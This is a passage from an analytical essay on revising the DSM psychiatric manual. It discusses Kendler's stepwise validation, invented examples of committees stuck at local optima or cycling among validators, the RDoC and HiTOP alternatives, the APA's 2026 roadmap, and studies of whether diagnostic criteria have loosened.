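Kendler added a further condition in a footnote, where he assumed that the present manuals were already "in the right ballpark". If they are radically wrong, he wrote, iteration won't fix them and psychiatry will need a revolution of the kind Kuhn described. This condition considerably weakens the claim that the starting point doesn't matter. It is also the hardest condition to check, because a committee would need some idea of the truth to know whether it had started close to it.

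Chang promised less than Kendler did. Isaac quotes him as denying that scientific progress can mean getting closer to the truth. For Chang, later thermometers are better by standards that scientists hold, such as consistency and precision. Kendler later moved some way towards this view. *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2014) lists twelve diagnoses that psychiatrists once used and then dropped, including neurasthenia, monomania and hysteria. Given that record, he thought, nobody could credibly claim that the current categories were finally the right ones. He suggested that a diagnosis is "more real" the better it connects with other things psychiatrists know, such as genetic risks, course and treatment response, and that committees should change it only when the change improves those connections. This standard is easier to apply, but it no longer guarantees that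 revisions from different starting points will arrive at the same categories.

The comparison with thermometers has another weakness. Unlike Chang, Isaac thinks successful measurement reveals stable features of the world, but his reason depends on numbers. The distance between 354 and 360.5 was fixed before anyone built a thermometer, so investigators can't make two readings agree by redefining a term. People who classify things have more freedom. When guinea pigs turned out to differ from typical rodents, zoologists could widen the category or narrow it. Psychiatric validators supply some numbers, such as the rate of illness among relatives, so revisions to the DSM aren't arbitrary. But a committee still has to combine several kinds of numbers into one decision.

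### A committee stuck at five

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose psychiatrists could give each possible cut-off for depression, from three symptoms to all nine, a single validity score between 0 and 1:

| Symptoms required | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

One committee starts with a threshold of three symptoms and moves one step at a time, but only when the score improves. It moves to four and then to five, where it stops with a score of 0.62 because six scores lower. Another committee starts at seven and takes the larger of the available improvements, moving to eight and then to nine, where the score is 0.74. Every change improved the score, but where each committee ended depended on where it started.

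The second committee was also lucky in the order the proposals came. Six scores slightly better than seven, so if someone had proposed six first, the committee would have accepted it and then moved on to five.

Scores might have two peaks like this if the symptoms reflected two conditions, a common mild one that a low cut-off identifies well and a rarer severe one that needs a high cut-off. Kendler and Gardner's twin data don't suggest this for depression, so the example only illustrates the logical point that improving a rule at every step doesn't guarantee reaching the best one available.

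In *DSM Issues* (2014), Kendler warned that if the present criteria are deeply flawed, small improvements may leave psychiatry stuck. He called this the "box canyon problem", after a canyon with no easy way out. He opposed trying to solve it by having experts agree on a better theoretical framework, because he thought it made no sense to require evidence for small changes and then make the biggest ones by consensus. He argued that people who want radically different criteria should develop them and show that they outperform the DSM before asking psychiatrists to switch.

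This reply works in the invented example. Someone studies the nine-symptom rule and reports a score of 0.74, and the committee moves there directly from the five-symptom rule. It could also move to eight symptoms, which scores 0.66, but a change of only two symptoms would not help. So the committee got stuck because it compared only neighbouring versions, not because it demanded evidence.

The data needed to test a very different definition may not exist. Kendler complained in the same article that research interviews and large surveys typically record only the DSM's own criteria, so such a definition may depend on symptoms that nobody asked about. One large revision is also harder to get approved than a series of small ones if a committee wants stronger evidence for larger changes, as DSM-5's scientific reviewers did. Finally, comparing the two approaches requires a common test, and Zautra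 (2024) argues in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* that the alternative research frameworks each use their own standard of validity, which makes any unified comparison difficult.

Kendler also preferred small steps because he expected researchers to find the causes of mental disorders through many small discoveries, which a committee can take in one at a time. If a biological test improved a diagnosis, the committee could add it to the criteria on the same terms as a new symptom. *DSM Issues* points out that DSM-5 had already done this for narcolepsy, where one criterion is a low level of the brain chemical hypocretin in the spinal fluid. Kendler wondered whether a genetic score could be used in the same way for schizophrenia. Researchers had combined data from 108 places in the genome into one measure of risk, and the odds of schizophrenia were 8 to 20 times as high for people in the highest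 tenth as for those in the lowest.

A descriptive category could gradually become a causal one in this way. But researchers choose such a test by comparing people who have the current diagnosis with people who don't. If the boundary of that diagnosis is in the wrong place, the test will partly reproduce the mistake.

### Three improvements and no progress

The cut-off example assumed that psychiatrists could rate a rule with a single number, but a rule can do better on some validators and worse on others. The seventeenth-century naturalist John Ray had a similar problem classifying whales. They have warm blood like horses and cows but fins like fish, and he saw no objective way to decide which trait mattered more. Rodríguez Puente describes two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One did better on reliability and follow-up, while the other gave diagnoses that were more stable over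 the long term and subtypes that ran more strongly in families.

Conflicts like this can do more than leave a committee undecided. In a second invented example, a committee has three sets of criteria, A, B and C, and three validators that rank them as follows:

| Validator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history | A | B | C |
| Course of illness | B | C | A |
| Response to treatment | C | A | B |

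The manual starts with B. The committee replaces B with A, which does better on family history and response to treatment. A few years later it replaces A with C, which does better on course and response to treatment. Then it replaces C with B, which does better on family history and course. Each revision was supported by two of the three validators, but after three revisions the manual is back to B. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox.

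Kendler attributed most of the wobble to changes in how much importance psychiatrists attach to different validators. In this example, that importance stays the same and all the data are correct. If a revision counts as an improvement when it does better on most validators, the committee has improved the manual three times and ended up with the version it started with.

Giving some validators more weight may not help. If family history counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, all three revisions still win, with 60% or 70% of the weight. The loop is sure to disappear only if one validator outweighs the other two combined, and then that validator alone decides. The American Psychiatric Association's priority list does not remove the loop either, because all three validators are on it.

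The committee could instead refuse any change that does worse on even one validator. This would prevent the loop, but it would also keep B forever, and the same rule would have kept A or C if the manual had started there. Solomon recommends that the DSM committees record why they made earlier revisions. This would help a little, because the committee would notice that the third proposal restored the original criteria, but it would still have to choose among A, B and C.

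A better solution is to measure how much each set of criteria gains or loses on each validator and add the results into one overall score. Such scores can't produce a loop, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The committee must then decide how much better a category must predict the course of an illness to make up for a given loss in how well it tracks family history, and data on families and patients can't settle that question.

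In 2021, Solomon and Kendler considered five ways of handling the difficulty: judging informally where the bulk of the evidence lies, giving some validators extra weight, using a formal rule, accepting that the evidence allows more than one answer, and bringing in values openly. Solomon explains that the first three are impartial only if everyone agrees on the method, and different methods can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. The other two may help people agree on a common set of diagnoses, but they don't make those diagnoses more valid. Rodríguez Puente reports that Solomon and Kendler also found any decision about how much evidence is enough to be partly arbitrary. They still thought the existing method was workable, and asked for more rigorous and reproducible ways of making the value judgements.

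### When convergence is plausible

The DSM's history gives limited support to Kendler's hope. According to Solomon, fifty years of research have made the categories more reliable and more valid, but psychiatrists have not continued to converge on a single classification. This is not quite a fair test of Kendler's method, because until DSM-5 the committees relied mainly on clinical experience and consensus. They have required validator evidence for each change for only a short time, and have made few changes in that time.

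Revisions can converge only if there is something stable to converge on. Physicists had evidence of this stability when methods with different assumptions gave the same result. Isaac's main example is the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, which physicists worked out from the random motion of small particles in a fluid and also from the electric charge on drops of oil. The equivalent in psychiatry would be family studies, follow-up studies and treatment trials that all supported the same boundary. A committee would then have fairly good reason to think its revisions were converging, but if the studies keep supporting different boundaries, there may be no single best one. The best boundary can also change, since Solomon notes that the course of an illness and its risk factors can differ between cultures and change over time.

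To rank its options consistently, the committee also has to fix a rule in advance for trading one validator against another, preferably before it knows which proposal the rule will favour. As the loop shows, keeping the same list of validators isn't enough. The committee can change the rule later, but it should then compare the old and new criteria again, because an earlier improvement may not count as one under the new rule.

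Each measured improvement has to be larger than the likely error in the studies. In the cut-off example, a study that overrated the six-symptom rule by 0.06 would persuade the committee to adopt it in place of the better five-symptom rule. This mistake could turn out well if a second one took the committee to seven, from which it could reach nine, but it would be odd to rely on errors to reach a better cut-off.

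The starting point matters more when the committee compares fewer alternatives. If it compares all seven cut-offs in the example, it will choose a cut-off of nine wherever it started. If it considers only the nearest alternatives, it has to start in the right region, and nobody can know whether it has. The same is true of a scheme for AI capabilities. Kendler's argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence for every change, but it only weakly supports keeping the changes small.

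## The case for replacing the scheme or building rivals beside it

Kendler's answer to the box canyon problem was that people who want very different criteria should first show that those criteria work better. Some critics think the DSM makes this hard to show, because it shapes what psychiatrists learn and what researchers study. They would loosen or replace the DSM before anyone has finished an alternative.

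G. Scott Waterman, a psychiatrist at the University of Vermont, agreed with Frances that the causes of mental disorders are not understood, but drew the opposite conclusion. In the exchange that Phillips and colleagues published, he called for major change "not because we have the answers, but because we do not." He wanted a manual that psychiatrists could easily alter in response to new findings and that was tentative enough that nobody would mistake it for settled knowledge.

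One of Waterman's examples was a patient with severe, recurrent depression and psychotic symptoms. Doctors trained on the DSM list alternatives to rule out, such as bipolar disorder or a mood disorder caused by drugs or a medical condition. He thought the illness more likely came from a combination of inherited vulnerabilities, life events, hormones and drugs. A doctor who has learned to pick one cause and exclude the others has no good way to record such a combination. Waterman also worried that students were spending time on these rules that they could have spent learning how genes and environments interact.

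Waterman recommended dropping the DSM's separate diagnostic axes and cutting the number of diagnoses, since not every form of distress needs a name. DSM-5 dropped the axes, but it has one more diagnosis than DSM-IV. Frances agreed with much of the criticism, but replied that Waterman underestimated the manual's value, offered no alternative and had not considered the risks and benefits of changing it. The reply is a little unfair, because a committee can delete a diagnosis without a new scheme. But the committee would have to know which diagnoses to delete and what would happen to the patients who have them, and Waterman didn't say.

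### Categories that people treat as real

Steven Hyman, a former director of the NIMH and a member of the DSM-5 task force, was more specific about how the manual holds research back. While DSM-5 was in preparation, he argued in Scientific American's *Slipping the 'Cognitive Straitjacket' of Psychiatric Diagnosis* that psychiatrists should have treated the DSM-III criteria as hypotheses to test. But people tend to believe that anything with a name is real, and insurers, drug regulators, grant reviewers and journal editors came to rely on the names. A researcher who suspects that two disorders are one may then struggle to fund or publish a study that ignores the line between them. The next committee has to revise the manual using studies designed around the old categories.

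Hyman's evidence that the lines between diagnoses are in the wrong places came largely from twin studies. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share half on average, so researchers can estimate how much of a condition is inherited by comparing the two kinds of pair. A Swedish study of 7,982 pairs found that autism spectrum disorders were about 80% heritable but shared many genetic risk factors with ADHD, tic disorders, learning disorders and problems with coordination. In an American study of 1,069 pairs of 11-year-old twins and their parents, the same inherited risk appeared in the parents as antisocial behaviour and dependence on alcohol or drugs, and in the children as ADHD, conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder. Families seem to pass on a broad risk that can lead to several diagnoses.

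These studies measured DSM disorders, so using the categories didn't stop researchers from finding evidence against them. Finding a replacement with the same data is harder. When two categories share a genetic risk, researchers can't tell from the overlap which symptoms or brain functions are responsible. Michael First made a related complaint in the third part of the exchange that Phillips and colleagues published. He said that thirty years of intensive research had not produced a single gene or biological marker useful for diagnosis, and he thought the DSM categories were at least partly to blame. He put most of the blame on the complexity of mental disorders, though, and either explanation would account for the lack of results.

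Hyman proposed leaving the criteria for individual disorders unchanged and regrouping the chapters into families of disorders that often occur together and seem to share genetic risks. Funders and journals could then invite researchers to ignore the divisions within a family. Doctors and insurers could carry on as before, and new studies that still used the individual criteria would remain comparable with old ones. This would avoid most of the problems that worried Frances, but it works only if grant reviewers and editors stop asking for the narrower diagnoses.

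### Classifying by cause

The philosopher Jonathan Tsou wanted to change the DSM's purely descriptive approach. The manual's stated aims are to help people communicate, guide treatment and support research, and Tsou argued in *DSM-5 and Psychiatry's Second Revolution* that a purely descriptive manual does well only at the first. Psychiatrists of any school can use it, but a category that mixes different causes is a poor guide to which treatment will work. Such a category is also hard to test. If depression is defined as having five of nine symptoms, then a person with five of them has depression, and no discovery about her brain could show otherwise.

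Tsou quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who pointed out that a person can have a brain tumour without any symptoms. Doctors define the disease by what is happening in the body and treat symptoms as evidence of it. If they understood psychosis in a similar way, they might be able to distinguish people who are becoming ill from the larger group who have mild symptoms but will never develop the disorder.

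The main danger is that the theory will be wrong. Tsou cited the philosopher Rachel Cooper's point that a classification based on a theory is only as good as that theory, and psychiatry had already had one bad experience with psychoanalysis. He therefore proposed a hybrid manual that would keep its lists of symptoms but also require evidence of a stable and distinctive biological process behind each disorder. He wanted critics from rival schools to take part in revisions so that no single theory would dominate.

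Schizophrenia would pass this test. The DSM requires at least two of five kinds of symptom, one of which must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. Tsou cites research that links delusions and hallucinations to too much dopamine activity in one brain pathway, and reduced emotion and motivation to too little in another. Histrionic personality disorder would fail, because Tsou found little evidence that any identifiable biological process causes its signs.

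Tsou requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is. For bipolar disorder, he accepts as evidence that it is heritable and looks much the same across cultures. Committees could therefore use his rule now, but heritability is weak evidence that the underlying process is distinctive. Autism was highly heritable in the Swedish twins but still shared genetic risks with several other conditions. A committee that required distinctiveness might have to remove autism, while one that accepted heritability as enough would keep many of the overlapping categories Hyman complained about.

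### What DSM-III had ready

Both sides can point to DSM-III, which successfully replaced the principle behind the manual. The push, in Kendler and First's terms, was strong. Tsou describes pressure on the American Psychiatric Association in the 1970s to supply clear diagnoses for insurance claims, and new drugs had given doctors more reason to care which disorder a patient had. But Spitzer also had a working alternative. He had helped write the Research Diagnostic Criteria, a set of counting rules for studies, and he applied the same method to the clinical manual.

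The method was meant to fix poor reliability, and researchers could test it quickly by having two people assess the same patients. They didn't need to know what caused the disorders or wait ten years to see who recovered. It probably also helped that fewer institutions depended on DSM-II than depend on the manual today, since, according to Tsou, the DSM became highly influential only after 1980.

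DSM-5's planners wanted a new framework to repair validity, but they didn't have one. In their 2002 research agenda, which Tsou quotes, Kupfer, First and Regier wrote that finding the causes of mental disorders might take "an as yet unknown paradigm shift". Even a good candidate would have taken years to test, because researchers would have had to follow patients to see whether it predicted the course of their illness better than the existing categories did.

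The planners had dimensional scales, but experts disagreed about which to use. Frances had met the same problem while preparing DSM-IV, when he hoped to include at least an optional scale for personality. He brought together the proponents of the competing scales to choose one or agree on a compromise. They failed because each stuck to his own scale, even when it barely differed from another.

DSM-III is therefore a good precedent for replacing a manual when the fault can be fixed without knowing the mechanism. It offers much less support for Tsou's proposal, which depends on biological evidence that psychiatrists have for only some disorders.

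### A research framework without diagnoses

Frances received a proposal for a new diagnostic system about once a month. Most were neat and plausible, but their supporters could make about equally good cases for them, so he saw no basis for adopting one over the others. He wanted the inventors to prove their systems outside the DSM while doctors kept using it.

The NIMH's Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which grew out of the institute's 2008 strategic plan, are the best-known attempt to do research this way. The framework is a grid in which each row is a basic function, such as fear or working memory, and each column is a way of studying it, through genes, molecules, cells, brain circuits, physiology, behaviour, people's own reports, or standard tests and tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses* lists the six domains that the rows are grouped into, which cover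 responses to unpleasant situations, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, arousal and regulation, and movement and sensation.

A conventional study might compare people with panic disorder to people with no diagnosis. Under RDoC, a researcher studying fear could instead recruit everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis. She could record their brain activity when they see a threatening picture, measure how strongly they startle, and ask how afraid they feel. She would then look for groups of people with similar results, and these groups may or may not match the DSM's diagnoses.

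So RDoC replaces the DSM only as a way of choosing whom and what to study. It has no cut-offs, and a doctor can't use it to tell whether a patient is ill. Cuthbert explains in *RDoC in future classification* that the NIMH did not start RDoC as a pilot for a new classification, whereas the Research Diagnostic Criteria had prepared the way for DSM-III. That makes it unfair to call RDoC a failure for not replacing the DSM in diagnosis, but it also means RDoC isn't yet the compelling alternative that Kendler and First asked for.

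Michael First called RDoC a true paradigm shift and expected its benefits to take years or decades to appear. Frances also thought it was the best hope for a revolutionary advance, but warned that budget cuts, a new director or a lack of findings could end it. RDoC could also repeat the problem Hyman described, because experts chose the rows of the grid at a series of conferences, and research on an important function they left out could be hard to get funded.

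When doctors and researchers use different schemes, research findings are also harder to apply to patients. If a study finds a treatment that calms an overactive fear circuit, a doctor still has to work out which of her patients with panic disorder or depression it would help. Joel Paris, a psychiatrist at McGill University, accepted this drawback and favoured separate manuals, because researchers have time for complicated measurements and doctors don't. Frances compared classifications to maps, which can show roads or geology depending on who needs them, but he preferred a single manual that was good enough for everyone, because it gave clinicians and researchers a common language.

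### Profiles instead of diagnoses

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is closer to a direct rival of the DSM. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes how a consortium of researchers built it from studies of which symptoms tend to occur together. The consortium ignored the DSM's boundaries where the data didn't support them and replaced yes-or-no diagnoses with scores on dimensions that run from normal to abnormal.

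The statistics behind this kind of system start with a simple model. Suppose that a person's score on symptom i depends partly on an unobserved dimension F, such as distress, and partly on something peculiar to that symptom:

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

The number λᵢ, called a loading, measures how closely the symptom follows the dimension. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the leftover parts eᵢ are unrelated to each other and to F, the correlation between two symptoms should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if worry has a loading of 0.8, low mood 0.7 and insomnia 0.5, worry and low mood should correlate at 0.56, and low mood and insomnia at 0.35. If insomnia and fatigue correlate much more than the model predicts, the researchers may need a separate dimension for them. They can then repeat the analysis on the dimensions to find broader ones.

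HiTOP has over 100 narrow dimensions at the bottom, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. These are combined into larger groupings, then six broad spectra, and finally a general factor for what all mental health problems have in common. A patient with three DSM diagnoses gets a single HiTOP profile with high scores on several dimensions. This deals with comorbidity, because problems that often occur together belong to the same spectrum. It also removes the need for a five-symptom cutoff, at least for describing people.

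Doctors still need cut-offs to decide whom to treat, but they also need them for blood pressure, where they have chosen them to manage the risk of heart disease. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab makes this comparison in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) and notes that DSM thresholds don't clearly optimise anything. Researchers using HiTOP could in principle choose one cut-off for starting a drug and another for offering a few sessions of therapy.

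Like the DSM, however, HiTOP describes symptoms without explaining what causes them. Insomnia and fatigue may be correlated because one dimension underlies both or because people who sleep badly get tired, and the model doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* points out that HiTOP also loses some detail about individuals, much as categories do, because it compresses many symptoms into fewer dimensions.

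### HiTOP compared with the DSM

Aftab reports that HiTOP's broad spectra do better than DSM categories. People's scores are more stable over time, the statistical structure is cleaner, and the links to validators are stronger. These are advantages for research, but HiTOP's designers chose its dimensions to fit the statistical structure of symptoms, so a cleaner structure is close to guaranteed. A result for a broad spectrum also may not help a doctor choose between two treatments for depression.

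The stronger link between HiTOP's dimensions and validators may come partly from using scores instead of yes-or-no diagnoses. Suppose that a symptom score follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.40 with how ill people are five years later. If researchers replace the score with a diagnosis that splits the group in half, the correlation falls to about 0.32. If only the top tenth get the diagnosis, it falls to about 0.23. The correlation falls because a diagnosis doesn't record how far each person is from the cut-off. A simple count of DSM symptoms would avoid much of this loss, so a fair test of HiTOP's dimensions should compare them with such counts as well as with diagnoses.

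The evidence on patient care is much thinner. *Modeling psychopathology* cites research in which clinicians rated descriptions based on HiTOP as more useful, but a doctor can find a description useful without treating anyone more successfully. *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification*, a 2025 review, found no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP in clinics improves outcomes. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clinics to plan treatment from either DSM diagnoses or HiTOP profiles and comparing how many patients recover.

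Existing treatment studies are hard to use for this purpose. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection*, also from 2025, reports that researchers measured the relevant dimensions in many different ways and often measured only those related to the patients' main diagnosis. A trial for depression, for instance, may have recorded low mood in detail without measuring suspiciousness. Even questionnaires meant to measure the same thing differed in how much weight they gave to emotional and physical symptoms. Part of the problem was the lack of a comprehensive, validated HiTOP questionnaire.

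These gaps support Hyman's view that the official categories limit what researchers can find out, even when they are free to look elsewhere. Leaving the DSM in place while researchers test rivals is reasonable only if someone pays to collect data that the DSM doesn't require. Insurers are a smaller obstacle than they might seem. *New Developments* describes a tool from HiTOP's clinical working group that matches HiTOP's dimensions to the World Health Organization's diagnostic codes, so that a clinic can try HiTOP and still bill insurers.

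### The 2026 roadmap

The American Psychiatric Association's January 2026 plan for the next manual, five papers by a committee that it had set up in 2024, takes something from both positions. It keeps the DSM's diagnoses but surrounds them with other kinds of information, in four domains:

| Domain | What a clinician would record |
|---|---|
| Contextual factors | Social and economic circumstances, development, other illnesses, daily functioning, quality of life |
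| Biomarkers and biological factors | Results from genetics, brain imaging, blood tests, cognitive tests or wearable devices |
| Diagnoses | A broad category such as psychosis, or a specific diagnosis when there is enough information |
| Transdiagnostic features | Problems that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety |

Aftab summarises the committee's example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record all three diagnoses and the severity of each. The clinician would also note the patient's low income, threatened job loss, childhood physical abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, an overreactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) on a scan, and anxiety as a problem that cuts across the diagnoses.

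The committee is considering ending the neutrality about causes that the manual has kept since 1980. It would state that biology and environment interact to produce mental disorders, while accepting that nobody understands the interaction well enough to define disorders by it. This is a much weaker commitment than Tsou wanted, because a general statement that causes interact doesn't help a committee decide whether to keep any particular diagnosis.

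The committee also saw a practical danger in classifying by cause. It describes what happened to Rett syndrome, which the DSM used to list with autism, in passages that Andy (2026) copied to an online forum in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*. DSM-5 dropped the syndrome after researchers had found its genetic basis, and some American insurers then stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms, although patients still needed the treatment. The committee wants conditions with a known biology to remain in the manual, because psychiatry would otherwise lose each disorder once its cause was explained.

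The biological domain would be nearly empty at first. Apart from tests for Alzheimer's disease, the committee found no biomarker that was accurate enough for routine diagnosis. It did identify four promising areas:

| Candidate | Finding |
|---|---|
| Psychosis "biotypes" | Brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests sort patients into three groups that cut across diagnoses; one finding about brain activity may predict a better response to the drug clozapine |
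| Genetic scores | People in the top tenth have 2.3 times the odds of schizophrenia |
| Inflammation | About 27% of depressed patients have a raised blood marker and respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the standard type |
| Brain circuits | About 25% of depressed patients have low activity in regions for cognitive control and respond poorly to the standard type |

The genetic score shows how far these candidates are from being diagnostic tests. If 1 in 100 people in the comparison group develop schizophrenia, odds 2.3 times as high mean that about 2 in 100 people in the top tenth do. The much larger figures of 8 to 20 that Kendler mentioned come from comparing the top tenth with the bottom tenth. The committee added that the scores may work less well in some populations and may give doctors little information beyond what they can get from family history.

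The two depression findings could be useful sooner, because they concern which treatment to choose. Both describe subgroups of people already diagnosed with depression, so they could improve treatment without showing whether the boundary of the diagnosis is in the right place. The psychosis researchers started with a wider group of patients, which allowed them to find divisions that the DSM doesn't make.

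The committee wants the new manual to be an online "living document", probably updated every year, with regular calls for improvements. The association already accepts proposals one at a time, so the main change would be the pace. Useful findings would reach doctors sooner, but researchers would have to track which year's criteria each study used. *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the association has not set a strict timeline or settled on a name, although the committee suggests *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*.

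Aftab welcomed much of the plan but criticised it for lacking a domain for psychological factors such as personality traits. He also wanted HiTOP in an appendix, where doctors could try it without giving up their usual diagnoses. *The DSM needs more than revision*, an editorial, objects more fundamentally, predicting that further refinement will make the manual more complicated without making it more useful. It proposes keeping only broad categories as a starting point for talking with patients about their circumstances and needs.

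The committee's plan also uses broad categories, as does Hyman's, where they are chapters. Such categories are attractive when causes are unknown because they drop doubtful distinctions without requiring new ones. In 2012, however, Frances rejected a proposal to sort nearly all mental illness into six large groups. He thought the groups would hide real differences between patients, and that regrouping disorders without new science was like rearranging furniture.

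### The objection about validity

In *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Nassir Ghaemi, a psychiatrist who lectures at Harvard Medical School, and his co-author Ruffalo argue that the plan misses the main problem and that psychiatrists must first ask whether the diagnoses are real. They say a search for the biology of a category that matches no illness will fail however good the scans are, and adding a patient's income and quality of life to the record won't help. Ghaemi had raised this with the committee's leaders and felt they gave it little weight.

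Ghaemi and Ruffalo present DSM-III as a warning. By their count, the Research Diagnostic Criteria contained 14 valid diagnoses, which DSM-III expanded to 292 within two years, so that 95% of the manual was invalid. The first edition of DSM-III actually had 265 diagnoses, and 292 is the figure for the 1987 revision, but this hardly changes the percentage. A bigger problem is that they count every unvalidated diagnosis as invalid, when some of the added disorders may be real but lack studies.

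Ruffalo and Ghaemi offer three ways forward. Ruffalo would rank the diagnoses in the DSM by how well the evidence supports them. Ghaemi would write new research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. They think the best option may be to abolish the DSM and let doctors rely on textbooks and research, using the World Health Organization's codes for billing. But according to the committee, the symptoms listed in the latest version of the WHO classification are well aligned with those in DSM-5, so abolishing the DSM would leave many of the same categories in use.

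The committee addressed this criticism in its January paper, before Ghaemi and Ruffalo's article appeared. In the passages Andy copied, the committee calls the concern valid but concludes that the field has no solution ready to adopt, other than giving up the whole enterprise. Clinicians have to treat people in the meantime, and researchers need some categories to start from, even to look for better ones. This is a fair answer to the proposal for new criteria, since the validators Ghaemi would use often support different boundaries. It doesn't answer Ruffalo's ranking, which requires no new categories and could use existing evidence.

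Aftab also asked for the manual to show how well supported each diagnosis is, since schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (a diagnosis for severely irritable children) now appear in it as equals. Charles Moser had already suggested rating diagnoses by the strength of their evidence while DSM-5 was being prepared. Frances found this "extremely appealing", though he expected the details to be difficult. Ratings would show researchers which categories to doubt without changing the criteria. But insurers would see the ratings too, and the experience with Rett syndrome suggests that some would stop covering the lowest-rated diagnoses.

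## What happens when a diagnostic threshold moves

Frances's case for leaving the manual alone rests on the factual claim that small changes of wording can have large effects that nobody foresaw. The new wording might cover many more people even if every clinician applied it exactly, or it might cover only a few more but lead clinicians, schools and drug companies to use the diagnosis differently. Researchers can measure how many people the wording covers by applying the old and new criteria to the same group. Finding out how the wording changed behaviour is much harder, because nobody can observe the same years with the old manual still in use.

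### The three DSM-IV changes

For attention deficit disorder, DSM-III-R required eight of 14 symptoms from a single list, which seemed to exclude children who were inattentive but not hyperactive, according to *Historical development of ADHD from 1753 to 2026*. DSM-IV brought back separate inattentive, hyperactive and combined types, so a child could qualify on inattention alone. Frances wrote in Psychiatric Times that field trials had predicted a 15% increase over the DSM-III-R rate. Reported rates then doubled or tripled. He attributed about a tenth of the rise to the wording, which fits his numbers, since a 15% increase would be 15% of the rise if rates doubled and 7.5% if they tripled. The estimate assumes that ordinary clinicians applied the criteria as those in the field trials did.

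Frances thought drug marketing had contributed most. In HuffPost, he pointed out that rates took off in the late 1990s, just after companies introduced expensive new drugs and the US Food and Drug Administration gave them more freedom to promote their products. He acknowledged that there was no definitive way to weigh marketing against better recognition of real cases. The timing is suggestive but not decisive. Mayes (2008) places the biggest increase in the 1990s, when doctor's visits for stimulant drugs rose fivefold. DSM-IV came out in the middle of that decade.

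The New Atlantis (2017) quotes David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, as saying in 2010 that DSM-IV's thresholds for ADHD were "too low" and had led to an "unreal" epidemic. But DSM-5 then made the diagnosis easier to get by raising the age before which symptoms must appear.

The rise in autism was much larger. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Autism rates have increased 60-fold. I played a role in that* (2025), Frances explained that his task force added Asperger's disorder for children whose symptoms were milder than those of classic autism and who might benefit from services. The task force expected a modest increase in autism-related diagnoses, based on what he called careful studies. Within about a decade the rate rose from an estimated 1 in 2,500 children to 1 in 150, and by 2025 it was 1 in 31.

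Frances gave two main reasons why the forecast was so wrong. Many school systems offer much more intensive help to children diagnosed with autism, which gives parents and clinicians a reason to use the diagnosis. Asperger's, unlike classic autism, was also easy to confuse with other disorders and with ordinary shyness or eccentricity. He also accepted that doctors would previously have missed or misdiagnosed some of the children.

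In *Overdiagnosis and Diagnostic Chaos*, Aftab, the psychiatrist who reviewed the 2026 roadmap, asks why any mislabelling should be the DSM's fault. For an autism diagnosis, DSM-5 requires lasting difficulties with social communication, restricted and repetitive behaviour, signs early in life, and significant impairment. Someone who meets all of these criteria is not just awkward, and Aftab thinks the criteria aren't to blame if clinicians ignore them. His point about blame is fair, and it also weakens Frances's case for restrictive wording, because such wording won't restrain clinicians who don't follow it.

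The effect of adding bipolar II is the hardest to estimate, because Frances's account in Phillips and colleagues gives no separate figure for the new category. Some of the change may have been relabelling. Suppose a clinic has 20 patients with bipolar disorder and 80 with depression, and its doctors rediagnose 14 of the depressed patients with bipolar II. The ratio of bipolar to depressed patients roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.52, although the clinic is treating the same 100 people. The value of the new diagnosis depends on whether the 14 do better on the treatment for bipolar disorder.

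### Whether successive editions became looser

In *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, Fabiano and Haslam (2020) tested whether the criteria themselves had loosened. They collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people at the same time under two consecutive editions. For each disorder, they divided the rate under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 10% of a group had a disorder under DSM-IV and 15% under DSM-5, the ratio would be 1.5, and the increase would be due to the looser wording, because the people were the same.

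The studies supplied 476 such ratios, enough for 123 comparisons of particular disorders. The two researchers reported the averages in The Conversation:

| Change of edition | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| DSM-III to DSM-III-R | 1.11 |
| DSM-III-R to DSM-IV | 0.95 |
| DSM-IV to DSM-5 | 1.01 |
| All changes together | 1.0 |

None of the three revisions had an average ratio reliably different from 1, so there was no general trend towards looser criteria. This is good evidence against the idea that every revision makes the manual more inclusive. It is weaker evidence about Frances's three cases, because calculating a ratio requires an earlier version of the same disorder, and Asperger's disorder and bipolar II were new. Haslam and Fabiano acknowledged that the manual had clearly expanded by adding disorders.

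An average of 1.0 can also hide large changes that cancel out. According to the paper's figures, which Aftab quotes, the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder became 66% more inclusive in DSM-5, while those for four personality disorders became stricter in DSM-IV. Some of the changes were intended. DSM-IV had left many patients with a residual diagnosis of "eating disorder not otherwise specified", so DSM-5 relaxed the rules for anorexia and bulimia, for instance by no longer requiring that a woman with anorexia had stopped having periods. Diagnoses of anorexia and bulimia rose and the residual diagnosis became less common, as the committee had wanted.

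Each revision of the criteria for attention deficit disorder covered more people than the previous edition, by 18% in DSM-III-R, 33% in DSM-IV and 17% in DSM-5. The last two figures could be due to chance, and the three come from different groups of people. But if all three are about right, they compound, and the DSM-5 criteria of 2013 would cover 84% more people than the DSM-III criteria of 1980. Because each revision looks modest on its own, a committee that compares its proposal only with the previous edition would miss this cumulative increase.

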